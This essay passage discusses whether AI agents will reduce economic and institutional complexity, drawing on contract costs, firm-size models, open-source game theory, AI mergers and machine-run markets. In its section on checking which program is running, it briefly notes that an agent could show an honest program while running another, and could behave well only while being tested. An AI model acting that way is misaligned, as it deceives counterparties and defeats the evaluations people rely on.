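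They also expect the effect to vary by industry. In fields where knowledge changes quickly, such as medicine or software, a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up to date over many clients, so large firms should lose work to small ones. Industries with expensive equipment or heavy regulation may consolidate instead. *Going Headless?* (2026) applies a similar argument to AI products. Customers have bought complete packages for accounting or law because combining separate components was too much trouble, and they will pay less for a package once an agent can combine them. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) points out that AI makes information cheaper but not the physical side of the business, such as running computers. It predicts that very small firms, some with only one person, will depend on a few very large ones for computing.

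### When cheaper contracts mean more contracting

Suppose an economy makes a million contracts a year at a cost of $1,000 each, or $1 billion in total, and AI cuts the cost per contract by 90 per cent, to $100. Total spending on contracting then rises only if the number of contracts grows more than tenfold. A thirtyfold increase would triple spending to $3 billion, while an eightfold increase would reduce it to $800 million.

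Economists describe this response with the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly the quantity people buy reacts to the price. If the number of contracts is proportional to p^(−ε), where p is the cost of one contract and ε is the elasticity, total spending is proportional to

p × p^(−ε) = p^(1−ε).

A fall in cost raises total spending when the elasticity ε is greater than 1 and lowers it when ε is less than 1. The thirtyfold rise corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.48. The economist William Stanley Jevons described the same effect in 1865, when he argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption.

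In the eightfold case the economy spends 20 per cent less on contracts but has eight times as many of them. Complexity also depends on how varied the contracts are. Thirty million individually negotiated agreements could make relations between the parties far more intricate than thirty million copies of one standard form, which might add no new rules. The number of contracts would fall only if something other than price changed, for example if one organisation took over work that several firms had done for each other, or if agents could rely on each other's promises without a contract.

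Filings in the US federal courts provide an early measure of how people respond when drafting becomes easier. People who sue without a lawyer have to write their own complaints, and chatbots now help them do it. Zhang and colleagues counted cases in 89 court districts, excluding prisoner petitions. Cases in which at least one side had no lawyer rose by 86 per cent, from 22,234 in the 2022 fiscal year to 41,377 in 2025, while other cases rose by 21 per cent.

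Prisoners' petitions served as the comparison, since any change in a particular court should have affected cases from inside and outside prison alike. By 2025 the share of cases with a self-represented party had risen by 6.6 percentage points more outside prison than inside, or by 5.7 points after an adjustment for earlier trends. Most of the rise came in cases where the plaintiff has to write a full complaint. In civil rights cases, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from an average of 26 per cent before ChatGPT to 38 per cent. In California's small-claims courts, where the complaint is a one-page form, filings did not rise.

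Measured against a longer baseline, the total has barely grown. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, compared the years since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the period from 2008 until then. Average quarterly filings by self-represented litigants rose by 55 per cent, but all civil filings rose by only 3 per cent, and filings by lawyers fell by about 3 per cent. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that total cases have risen by 29 per cent since 2022, but part of that rise was a recovery, because cases with lawyers on both sides were still slightly below their 2019 level in 2025.

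The cheaper way of suing has therefore become much more common, while the number of lawsuits has perhaps risen only a little. Neither study can prove that AI was the cause. Some of the burden may also have moved to the courts, which still have to deal with every complaint. Cohen-Sasson found that 61 per cent of complaints with signs of AI drafting were dismissed, against 54 per cent of similar complaints without them. Total spending on lawyers has not obviously fallen either. Household spending on legal services stayed above its pre-pandemic trend, and revenue at the largest US law firms grew by 13 per cent in 2025, although their lawyers billed almost the same number of hours.

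### Finer specialisation or one giant firm

Adam Smith argued in 1776 that the size of the market limits the division of labour. A village can keep a general doctor busy, but only a large city has enough hand injuries to support a full-time hand surgeon. If AI agents make it cheap to find and hire a specialist anywhere in the world, each specialist can serve a larger market, and narrower trades become viable. *Welcome New Players*, a Foresight Institute book chapter on cooperation with AI, extends this argument to the agents themselves. It predicts that markets many orders of magnitude larger than today's would bring a rapid increase in specialised knowledge and in goals. The chapter argues for this prediction but does not test it.

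Copies of one AI model may have less reason than people to specialise. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), Imas, Koh and Legg of Google DeepMind describe a model economy in which every firm needs both coding and writing. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills, a kind of average that falls sharply if either skill is weak:

competence = 2 / (1/coding + 1/writing).

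A coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a competence of 1.8, and so does a writer with those scores reversed. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 on each skill and has a competence of 5, nearly three times as high. Copies of one AI model all have the same strengths and weaknesses, so a thousand of them have the same competence as one. To gain from mixing skills, they would need to work with people or with different models.

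Imas and colleagues also give each worker a coordination score for how well it works with others. Larger firms can divide work more finely, but their members have to spend more attention on each other. With the numbers the researchers chose, the size at which output per worker is highest is

best size = 1.75 / (1 − s) − 1,

where s is the average coordination score. A score of 0.75 gives a firm of 6, a score of 0.97 gives one of about 57, and a score of 0.99 gives one of 174. Skill at coding or writing does not appear in the formula. If AI gets better at its tasks but no better at working in groups, firms with the same mix of workers produce more without growing.

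Above a score of 1 there is no best size, because every additional member raises the output of the average worker. In a large enough market, one AI firm then ends up producing almost all of the output. Imas and colleagues give several reasons why AIs might score above 1 when people have not. Human attention is limited, people lose information whenever they hand over work, and each employee has personal ambitions. Copies of a model can pass on complete files and notes, and their owner can give them a common objective.

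Current AI teams appear to be well below the line. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Toby Ord in which ten times as many agents produce only about three to five times as much, although these estimates ignore the value of finishing sooner. They also cite evidence that start-ups built around AI employ about 25 per cent fewer people than similar young companies. In their model, which fits both findings, firms can shrink while AI improves at individual tasks and then grow suddenly once AI coordinates well enough, so small firms today are weak evidence against a giant firm later.

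The giant firm is a result of the model, and the researchers do not offer it as a forecast. They note that regulation, limited computing capacity and competition between AI companies could each prevent it. Even in the model, firms that employ people survive in smaller markets. *The Headless Firm* also objects, in an argument that goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, that no central planner, human or AI, can process all the local information in a large and fast-moving economy, so independent firms will adapt faster. This objection is weaker against a firm whose copies work in every location and can act on what they find there, though the firm would still have to check that the copies were pursuing its aims.

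If a giant firm turned 500 suppliers into 500 departments, the invoices and lawsuits between them would mostly disappear, but the economy would have as many kinds of job as before.

### A century of American transactions

Several inventions before AI, such as the telegraph and the telephone, made coordination cheaper. If people usually coordinate less when coordination gets cheaper, the share of the economy devoted to making deals should have fallen. *Measuring the Transaction Sector in the American Economy, 1870-1970* (Wallis and North, 1986) was the first serious attempt to measure that share.

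They separated the cost of making things from the cost of exchanging them. For someone buying a house, the cost of the exchange is everything the buyer spends that the seller does not receive, such as a lawyer's fee and the weekends spent on viewings. They counted only paid services, because there is no record of the unpaid time. They included all of finance, insurance, property, and wholesale and retail trade. In other industries, they added up the wages of people who mainly bought, sold, coordinated or monitored, such as managers, clerks, foremen and inspectors.

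They found some cases hard to classify. They left out transport because delivering a sofa changes what the customer gets, just as building it does. They were less sure about locks and police. A castaway who fits a lock to keep a monkey out of his hut is protecting property but not exchanging anything with anyone. In the end they included police and guards but reported their contribution separately.

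By this measure, the transaction sector grew from about a quarter of the US economy in 1870 to roughly half in 1970. The simplest explanation is that demand for coordination rose sharply as it became cheaper, as in the thirtyfold example. A factory that could telephone customers across the country sold to far more of them and needed more clerks, salespeople and accountants.

The figures have other possible explanations. The measure leaves out the bargaining done by a family that once sold eggs to its neighbours but counts the full wages of a supermarket's buyers, so part of the growth may be work that moved from unpaid to paid. The share can also rise even if the number of deals stays the same. If a firm spends $75 on production and $25 on transactions, and better machines cut its production costs to $25, transactions go from a quarter of the total to half, although the firm does exactly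 the same amount of buying and selling. American factories became much more productive over that century, so this effect could be large.

A large transaction sector is not necessarily wasteful. Wallis and North treat transacting as productive because people pay for it only when they expect to gain more than it costs. Wallis and North (1988) later asked whether national income should exclude these costs. The figures show that a century of better communications did not shrink the part of the economy that deals with coordination.

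### Laws, wars and diminishing returns

Written law has also expanded. Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues, in *Complex societies and the growth of the law* (2020), found that the federal statutes of the United States and Germany grew considerably from 1994 to 2018, both in length and in the number of references from one rule to another. The main reason was the expansion of the welfare state and of the taxes that pay for it.

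The internet spread during the same years, so cheaper communication clearly did not stop laws from multiplying. But this growth is weak evidence about coordination costs, because welfare and tax laws reflect political choices about how to treat people. A market in which agents trade computing time would have no obvious need for a pension code. Longer laws are also not always harder to follow, because a detailed rule can be easier to apply than a vague one.

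Over longer periods, the strongest pressures towards complexity may have come from outside the market. *The Seshat Project Helps to Single Out Those Theories on Socio-Political Evolution*, a summary by CSH, the research institute where Peter Turchin leads the work, describes a test of rival theories of why societies became larger and more complex. The Seshat databank team used more than 100 variables and covered 373 societies between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. The team modelled how societies change over time and compared how well each theory's proposed causes explained the record. The best explanation combined more productive farming with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry. Groups fought over land and resources, and larger societies that could store information and mobilise many people tended to win.

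This result depends on patchy records from the distant past, and it concerns the size and administration of states. Military technology might also partly be a proxy for something else that spread along the same routes, such as trade or ideas. Still, the result suggests that rivalry mattered more than the cost of making agreements. By that logic, rivalry between the owners of AI agents could make organisations more complex, as well as relationships.

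The anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that such growth eventually stops being worthwhile. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), he described complexity as a way of solving problems that consumes resources. A society facing a food shortage or an invasion appoints officials, trains specialists and writes rules. It tries the easiest and most effective solutions first, so each later addition tends to take more resources and achieve less. In the end people pay heavy taxes for little benefit, and the society has no reserves for the next crisis. Tainter defined collapse as a rapid loss of complexity.

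Tainter's main example was the western Roman Empire. Conquest paid for itself while Rome was seizing the treasuries of rich neighbours. Later emperors had to defend long borders with revenue that came mostly from taxes on farming. They put less silver in the coins, enlarged the army and administration, and raised taxes, which weakened the farmers who paid them. In later work Tainter contrasted this with the Byzantine Empire, which lost much of its territory in the seventh century and survived by simplifying its administration and army.

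Historians have other explanations for the fall of Rome, including invasion, disease and civil war. Tainter's theory is also hard to test, because it is hard to measure what a society gains from one more layer of officials. Diminishing returns are easier to recognise after a collapse than before one. The Seshat results fit a weaker version of the idea, that complexity may have a ceiling that depends on technology. According to CSH, the largest societies grew quickly after inventions such as iron smelting and cavalry, then stayed at about the same size until the next breakthrough.

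### Why AI agents may not follow the human pattern

AI could raise that ceiling. In Tainter's account, complexity becomes a burden because farmers have to feed the officials. AI clerks need electricity and computers, but if each one costs very little, a society could keep adding worthwhile layers of rules and checks well beyond what Rome could afford.

The same low cost could make simplification easier. Human legislatures add laws more readily than they remove them, partly because hardly anyone can read the whole code and see which parts are redundant. AI agents could reread the whole code every night and look for redundant parts. People also defend the institutions that employ them, whereas a company can reassign a thousand copies of a model at once. The people who own the agents or profit from a rule could still resist its removal.

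We can't tell from human history which effect would be stronger, because every past society relied on human coordinators. In the terms of Imas and colleagues, all of these societies had a coordination score below 1, so they don't show what happens above it. Population, wealth and technology also tended to grow together, which makes it hard to tell how much complexity came from cheaper coordination and how much from there being more people with more to trade.

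Conflicts of interest, such as the one between a buyer's agent and a seller's, are more likely to persist among AI agents. Faster agents would remove the reason for human institutions that exist because clerks are slow, but not for those that exist because people break promises.

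## Game theory: whether capable agents can do without institutions

Many human institutions exist because people cannot tell whether a promise is sincere. A customer who pays a builder a deposit does not know whether the builder intends to finish the job. The contract records what the builder promised, a court can order compensation, and a bad reputation would drive away future customers. All three make the promise believable because they leave the builder worse off for breaking it.

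Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AI agents with different owners agree to swap data, and each can send good data or junk. The payoffs below come from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026).

| | B sends good data | B sends junk |
|---|---|---|
| A sends good data | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
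| A sends junk | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Whatever B does, A gains one point by sending junk, and B is in the same position. Both therefore send junk and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had sent good data. Game theorists call sending good data "cooperating" and sending junk "defecting".

A court solves the problem if it fines defectors more than one point, because cooperating then scores higher whatever the other agent does. Reputation can solve it too. Suppose each swap is followed by another with probability d, and an agent that defects once never gets good data from its partner again. An honest agent can expect 2 / (1 − d) points in total, while a cheat gets 3 once and nothing afterwards, so the honest agent does better when d is greater than 1/3.

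Capable AI agents might cooperate without fines or a shared history. They could read each other's programs, merge into a single agent, or trust each other because they are copies with the same values.

### Agents that read each other's programs

Nobody can look inside a builder's head, but a program is a text that another program can read. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagined a game in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other before choosing what to do. Both players might submit this one:

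*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The two texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If B's owner instead submits a different program in the hope of getting 3, the texts no longer match, so A's program defects and B gets at most 0. The same is true for A's owner, so neither owner gains by switching. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. The agents cooperate in a single encounter, without a court or any prospect of meeting again.

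Tennenholtz also proved more generally that, in any game, programs of this kind can sustain any outcome that the players' strategies can produce, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others tried to minimise its payoff. This includes very unequal deals. In the data swap, A might always cooperate while B cooperates only 40 per cent of the time, giving A an average of 0.2 and B 2.6. A has no reason to switch, because the alternative is 0. The agents therefore still have to decide which of the many deals these programs can enforce they will make.

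The rule about identical programs is also brittle. Two programmers who both thought of this rule would probably write it differently, and one extra space would make their programs defect against each other. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a world of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

Their alternative, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which says that if a system of logic can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. "Both FairBots cooperate" meets this condition, because if a proof of it existed, both programs would find the proof and cooperate. So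 the proof exists, and they cooperate even if their programmers used different languages.

Proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible in practice, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) replaces the proof with a simulation. Its program cooperates with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates the other program to see how that program would treat it, and does the same. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, but every step has a 5 per cent chance of ending the chain, so the chain averages 19 simulations. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it. A program that always defects gets only 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 on average against this program. Designers do not have to choose the same method,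 because *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the simulating program and FairBot can cooperate with each other.

Simulation is harder in larger groups, because if every program has to simulate two others, each simulation starts nearly two more on average, and the process may never finish. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which they use to decide when to stop. They also prove that without a shared sequence, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem. A group of agents would therefore need a source of random numbers that they all trust, and that source would itself be a small institution.

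### Checking which program is running

An agent could show its partner an honest program and run a different one on its own servers. Duclaux and colleagues studied games in which each player can always swap its program for one that behaves differently but looks the same to the other side. They found that if neither player chooses at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the ordinary game, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma. Testing an agent before dealing with it has the same weakness, since an agent that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over.

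Partial information may still be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues gave each of eight simple programs only a hint about which of the others it was facing. When programs required at least a 50 per cent probability of a suitable partner before cooperating, the hint had to remove 14 per cent of the uncertainty about the partner's identity. When they required 80 per cent, the hint had to remove 48 per cent of the uncertainty, and at 47 per cent every equilibrium was mutual defection. When they required certainty, the hint had to identify the partner exactly.

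The 14 per cent figure is encouraging, but it depends on each program knowing that its partner was one of only eight. The owner of a real agent could alter it in countless ways. Some computer chips can certify which program they are running, but both agents then have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### Agents that merge

In *trade or merge?*, Dai (2008) proposed a way to avoid much of this checking. Companies that merge avoid some of the costs of trading with each other, but they have to supervise managers and employees who have aims of their own. Two AIs could build a third that pursues a weighted average of their goals, and then transfer all their information and property to it. The new AI would have no private aims, so nobody would need to supervise it. The original AIs would only have to check its design once, during construction, which Dai thinks is much easier than finding out what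 program an existing AI is running.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, gives an example with numbers. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. If the robot gives a weight of w to Alice's goals and 1 − w to Bob's, its options score as follows:

- the whole cake to Alice: 30w
- half each: 20w + 20(1 − w) = 20
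- the whole cake to Bob: 30(1 − w)

The robot shares the cake if w is between 1/3 and 2/3. With equal weights, for example, sharing scores 20 and each of the other options scores 15. Alice and Bob need no contract about the cake because the robot already works for both of them.

The arrangement becomes more complicated if they disagree about the facts. Suppose Alice is 90 per cent sure the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will look green. Both would then rather bet the cake on the colour than share it, since each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet and only 20 from sharing. Critch proves that a robot with fixed weights always leaves at least one of them worse off than the bet would. To do as well as possible for both, the robot has to track each owner's beliefs and shift weight towards whichever owner predicts better. If the weights start equal and the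 cake looks red, the robot multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Alice then has 90 per cent of the total weight, which is above two-thirds, so she gets the whole cake.

A merged agent would make this adjustment after every observation its founders had disagreed about. The founders would need no treaty between them, but the agent would keep a permanent record of whose predictions had been right, and a founder that predicted poorly could lose almost all influence over it.

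In a later essay, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that AIs that can merge would have no reason to use laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai was replying to the economist Robin Hanson, who hoped that robots would settle their disputes under the same law that protected people's property.

Current AI models do not contain a list of goals with numbers attached, so there is nothing obvious to average. The sceptic who opened the online discussion *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well* also doubts that AIs could learn much from each other's code, and compares this to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans. One reply is that AIs could negotiate over the design of a successor and build it together, without any formula. That might work, but they would still have to check what the successor valued, which nobody can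 yet do reliably for a large neural network.

Merging might also stop before only one agent is left. Dai considers minds that rewrite their own goals instead of building a successor, perhaps with a trusted third party to confirm the changes. Once only two groups remain, there is no third party to do this, so they might not merge.

### Copies with the same values

Copies might be able to trust each other without merging. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines an economy whose workers are computer copies of scanned human brains. Copies of the same person form a clan and trust each other more than they trust outsiders. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* applies similar reasoning to a company in which every worker is an AI that tries to do what the chief executive wants. Such a company would avoid nearly all the costs of employees having different aims, such as monitoring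 and office politics.

Even a group that works well together needs some organisation. In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo expects the members of such a group to cooperate when their individual incentives favour it, without assuming that they share goals. He says they will need structures and norms for working together and sharing information. The rules of a debate, for example, affect how easily the group can find out which side is right. Ngo thinks a group of AIs could redesign such rules to suit itself, so it would still have institutions, though they might change quickly.

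Copies may also end up working for rival owners. One participant in the discussion about coordination asked what would happen if billions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann were working on servers around the world. Another expected most of them to side with the people who created them or worked with them most closely, and doubted that cooperating with a near-copy of oneself would be easy. In animal societies, too, a common stake in the group may matter more than kinship.

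Rival copies might still cooperate because they think alike. If two copies face the same prisoner's dilemma and reason identically, they will make the same choice. Each will get 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, so both should cooperate. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality, and thought it was enough for the players to know that they had similar minds. Barasz and colleagues describe that claim as controversial, to say the least. The argument is weaker for copies with different instructions and memories, because they may not reason identically. It is also of little use to copies bargaining on opposite sides of a sale.

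Comparing programs would not settle the matter either. Two copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers learned in training, but an instruction to cheat would be in the text that the owner gives the agent, so an agent that checked only its partner's weights would miss it. How readily copies agree in practice has to be tested experimentally.

### Bargaining with secrets

Agents that could enforce any agreement would still have to reach one, and secrets can prevent this even if both sides reason perfectly. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983 for one seller who owns a single item and one buyer who might want it. Their theorem has these conditions:

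- each side knows what the item is worth to itself, but knows only the range and probabilities of what it is worth to the other;
- the two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere within its range;
- the ranges overlap, so that trade may or may not be worthwhile;
- both sides care only about their average gain in money.

Under these conditions, no procedure can ensure that the buyer and seller trade whenever the buyer values the item more, unless someone forces them to take part or an outsider adds money. The buyer gains by pretending to value the item less, and the seller gains by pretending to value it more. A procedure that removes these incentives either needs more money than the two pay in or prevents some worthwhile trades.

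Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The best procedure that needs no outside money then allows a trade only if the buyer's value is at least $25 above the seller's, so a buyer who would pay $60 and a seller who would accept $45 don't trade. Over many such pairs, 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the loss is only about 16 per cent of the total possible gain.

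None of the conditions concerns the agents' intelligence, so smarter agents face the same limit. They could escape it by revealing their private information. A buyer's agent could reveal its instructions to prove the most it is allowed to pay, but a seller who knew that the maximum was $60 could ask for $59. Many owners would therefore prefer an agent that nobody can read. A neutral program could inspect both agents in private and choose a price between the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum, but both owners would have to trust it. The loss also shrinks in a market with many buyers and sellers, because each trader has less influence over the price.

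Agents negotiating a merger face the same temptation. Critch points out that Alice may exaggerate how well she would do on her own so that Bob agrees to give her goals more weight.

### The race to commit first

Agents that can prove what they will do can also use this ability to make threats. Suppose two agents have 10 units to divide and would normally take 5 each. If one irrevocably commits to taking 7, the other can accept 3 or get nothing. If both commit to taking 7, neither gets anything.

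Each agent therefore wants to commit first. It may even want to commit before thinking about what the other will do, because an agent that learns of an earlier commitment has a reason to give in to it. In 2019, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo called this a commitment race. AI agents might be especially prone to such races, because they can act within milliseconds and may be able to make promises they cannot take back.

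One defence, suggested by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is to refuse unfair demands often enough to make them unprofitable. If the second agent accepts a demand for 7 out of 10 only 70 per cent of the time, the first gets 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 on average, slightly less than the 5 it would get from an equal split. This works only if the first agent knows about the policy before it commits itself. Agents that disagree about what is fair would also lose some deals, although fewer than if they refused every unfair demand.

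AI Impacts' *Arguments for AI x-risk from destructive multi-agent dynamics* points out that rivals in an arms race may slow down if they know more about who is ahead. A commitment race is harder to slow because ignorance can be an advantage in it. The agents could agree that no commitment counts until all of them have had time to think, but something would have to enforce the waiting period.

### Where the complexity goes

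Program equilibrium, merging and shared values could each remove treaties, contracts and courts between agents. Most of these mechanisms would add something else in place of those institutions, and we can roughly estimate how much program equilibrium would add.

Duclaux and colleagues checked their theory in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. The Lean code is about 159,000 lines long, although the programs it mainly deals with would fit on a few pages. Even so, two pairings among their eight programs depend on an open mathematical question. A program sometimes cooperates only because it searched for a proof and found none, and proving that a search will fail can take longer than the search itself.

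That is a lot of machinery for a game with two choices, but most of it is general logic that could be reused for the next pair of programs, and AI agents wrote most of it in about two months. Proofs about real agents would be far harder, because a neural network has billions of weights and no short description of what it will do.

Language models have also played games of this kind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could read a program and predict whether it would keep cooperating with a partner that always cooperated. The best model predicted correctly about 88 per cent of the time. Agents built on one model, Kimi K2, then wrote programs to play against each other over ten rounds, and could rewrite their programs between rounds.

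In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time. Early versions inspected the opponent's code, but later ones mostly copied the opponent's previous move, much as people rely on reputation. The agents had not stopped reading code altogether, since they could still study the opponent's last program before writing a new one.

In the other game, two players collected coins on a grid and could harm each other by taking the wrong colour. The programs for this game grew more complex in almost every round. Both results come from one model and ten runs of each pairing, but they suggest that transparency alone does not determine whether agents use simple rules. A simple rule was enough in the prisoner's dilemma because each player had only two possible moves.

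Relational complexity would probably fall if agents could read each other's code, because one program could deal with every partner in the same way. Institutional complexity might fall much less, because somebody would still have to certify the chips, supply the random numbers and decide which proofs to accept, and a merged agent would need its own rules for weighing its founders' goals. The reduction would be largest where agents could reuse the same checks. For example, a million partners could rely on one proof that a program will carry out its commitments, though they would need a new proof whenever the owner updated the program.

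## Markets already run by machines

Financial markets have the longest record of machines dealing with machines. Programs there have traded with each other for decades, usually without a person approving each trade. Researchers in market microstructure, the study of how detailed trading rules shape prices and behaviour, have followed the change closely. If capable machines need fewer institutions, trading rules should have become simpler as computers replaced people on the trading floor. Some did become simpler, but others became far more intricate, partly because of regulators.

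An exchange usually keeps an order book, which is a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has accepted yet. The best offer to sell a share might be $10.02 and the best offer to buy it $10.00. Someone who wants the share at once pays $10.02, while someone more patient can add an offer to buy at $10.01 and wait. The exchange fills the offers with the best price first, and fills offers at the same price in the order they arrived. Market makers are traders who keep offers both to buy and to sell in the book and earn the spread, which is the gap between the two prices.

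### Traders that bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that chose prices at random, had no strategy and learned nothing. Their only constraint was a budget limit, which stopped buyers from bidding more than an item was worth to them and sellers from asking less than it cost them. This limit was enough to raise efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders achieve, close to 100 per cent.

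A small market shows why random bids can do so well. Four buyers value an item at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers have costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The largest possible gain comes from three trades, in which the three keenest buyers purchase from the three cheapest sellers:

(100 + 90 + 70) − (30 + 45 + 65) = 120.

The prices do not affect this total, because a seller gains whatever a buyer overpays. The buyer with a value of 100 often draws a high bid, so it will probably find a seller. The buyer with a value of 70 and the seller with a cost of 65 can easily fail to trade, but that would lose only 5 and leave the market 96 per cent efficient.

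Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency came largely from the auction's structure and hardly at all from the traders' intelligence. A short set of rules can therefore produce most of the coordination, at least when the aim is to get items to the people who value them most. But efficiency does not measure who receives the gains, and random traders never try to manipulate anyone.

The result also holds only where the rules give traders plenty of chances to correct a bad bid. In the simulation, traders drew new random prices after each trade. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the experiment and found that its outcome relied on an assumption about the trading procedure that nobody had noticed. When *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removed the repeated draws, the budget limit no longer guaranteed an efficient market,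 and traders that could learn did much better than random ones.

### The same models under five sets of rules

Language models are far more capable than random programs, but their results still depend heavily on the rules. Chupilkin (2026), in *Artificial Institutions*, a study from August 2026, put agents into a market with exactly the four buyers and four sellers described above. Each agent knew only its own value or cost and the history of earlier rounds. Chupilkin kept all of this the same and changed only the trading rules:

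- In a call market, everyone submits a sealed price, and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks.
- In a continuous double auction, agents arrive one at a time and either accept a standing offer or add their own, as in an order book.
- In a posted-offer market, sellers name prices and buyers take them or leave them.
- In a posted-bid market, buyers name the prices.
- In bilateral bargaining, a random buyer and seller each make one proposal and trade if their prices overlap.

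He ran ten markets of five rounds for each combination of model and rules. The table shows what percentage of the possible gains the agents achieved.

| Rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Posted offers | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
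| Posted bids | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |
| Average | 72.7 | 81.0 | 56.9 | 68.8 | |

The averages for the five sets of rules differ by up to 32 percentage points, and those for the four models by up to 24, so the choice of rules mattered about as much as the choice of model. The effect of the rules also differed between models. Gemini was perfect in the call market but the worst of the four in the continuous auction, so testing it under only one set of rules would have been misleading.

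The rules also affected how the gains were split. Buyers received 84 per cent when sellers named the prices but only 14 per cent when buyers did. The agents that named prices often made them generous enough to attract a partner, and so gave most of the gains to the other side.

Chupilkin's software capped every bid at the buyer's value, so his agents had the same budget limit as Gode and Sunder's random traders. The agents scored 71.5 per cent in the continuous auction, well below the random traders' near-perfect score, but the two results are not directly comparable because each agent had only one turn per round and could not try again. The four models date from 2025, and newer ones may bargain better.

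The call market did best on average and is also the simplest for the agents, since they only state a price and a program does the rest. Bargaining in pairs, with no institution between buyer and seller, did worst. This is evidence against the idea that capable agents will do well without any market institutions.

### The race for speed

Intelligent traders, unlike random ones, can also look for ways to profit from the market's rules. One of the most expensive examples in modern markets comes from the rule that an exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival.

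Suppose a market maker offers to sell shares in a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, for $100.00. The price of a related contract then jumps in Chicago, and everyone can see that the fund is now worth $100.05. Ten fast traders try to buy at the old price while the market maker tries to cancel its offer. Even if all eleven react equally quickly, the market maker has a one in eleven chance of cancelling in time. To cover such losses, it has to set a wider gap between its buying and selling prices, which its other customers pay.

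Traders can always gain by being slightly faster than their rivals, which economists call latency arbitrage. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) argues that this is a symptom of flawed market design. To gain speed, traders have built microwave links between cities, rented space beside the exchanges' computers and moved their trading programs from software into hardware. They once competed over thousandths of a second and now compete over millionths or billionths. According to the slides of *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate*, this spending has not competed the profits away. Like the apes in Humphrey's ratchet, each firm has to improve just to keep its place.

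Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) made the first thorough measurement of high-frequency trading races in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, using nine weeks of messages sent to and from the London Stock Exchange in autumn 2015. Ordinary trading records show only successful orders, but these messages also included failed attempts to buy or cancel, so the researchers could see who had lost each race.

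The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 per cent of races, the winning message reached the exchange slightly after a losing one but was processed first because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22 per cent of trading volume. The researchers estimated that races in stock markets worldwide were worth about $5 billion a year, and calculated that ending them would cut investors' trading costs by 17 per cent.

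The worldwide figure is extrapolated from one exchange in 2015, so it is only a rough guide. Aquilina and colleagues also note that electronic trading has made trading cheaper overall, and the races offset part of that saving.

Six firms won 82 per cent of the races, so speed did not produce a wide variety of competitors. These firms mostly won by buying or selling at outdated prices that other traders had failed to withdraw in time. The added complexity was in cables, antennas and specialised chips, which do not increase the number of goods on sale or ways to trade them.

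Machines and an old human rule together caused this race. Exchanges served customers in order of arrival long before computers, but nobody on a trading floor could exploit a gap of a few millionths of a second. The regulation that US officials now blame for much of the complexity in American markets cannot explain the races in London, because Britain had no equivalent.

### More exchanges, order types and middlemen

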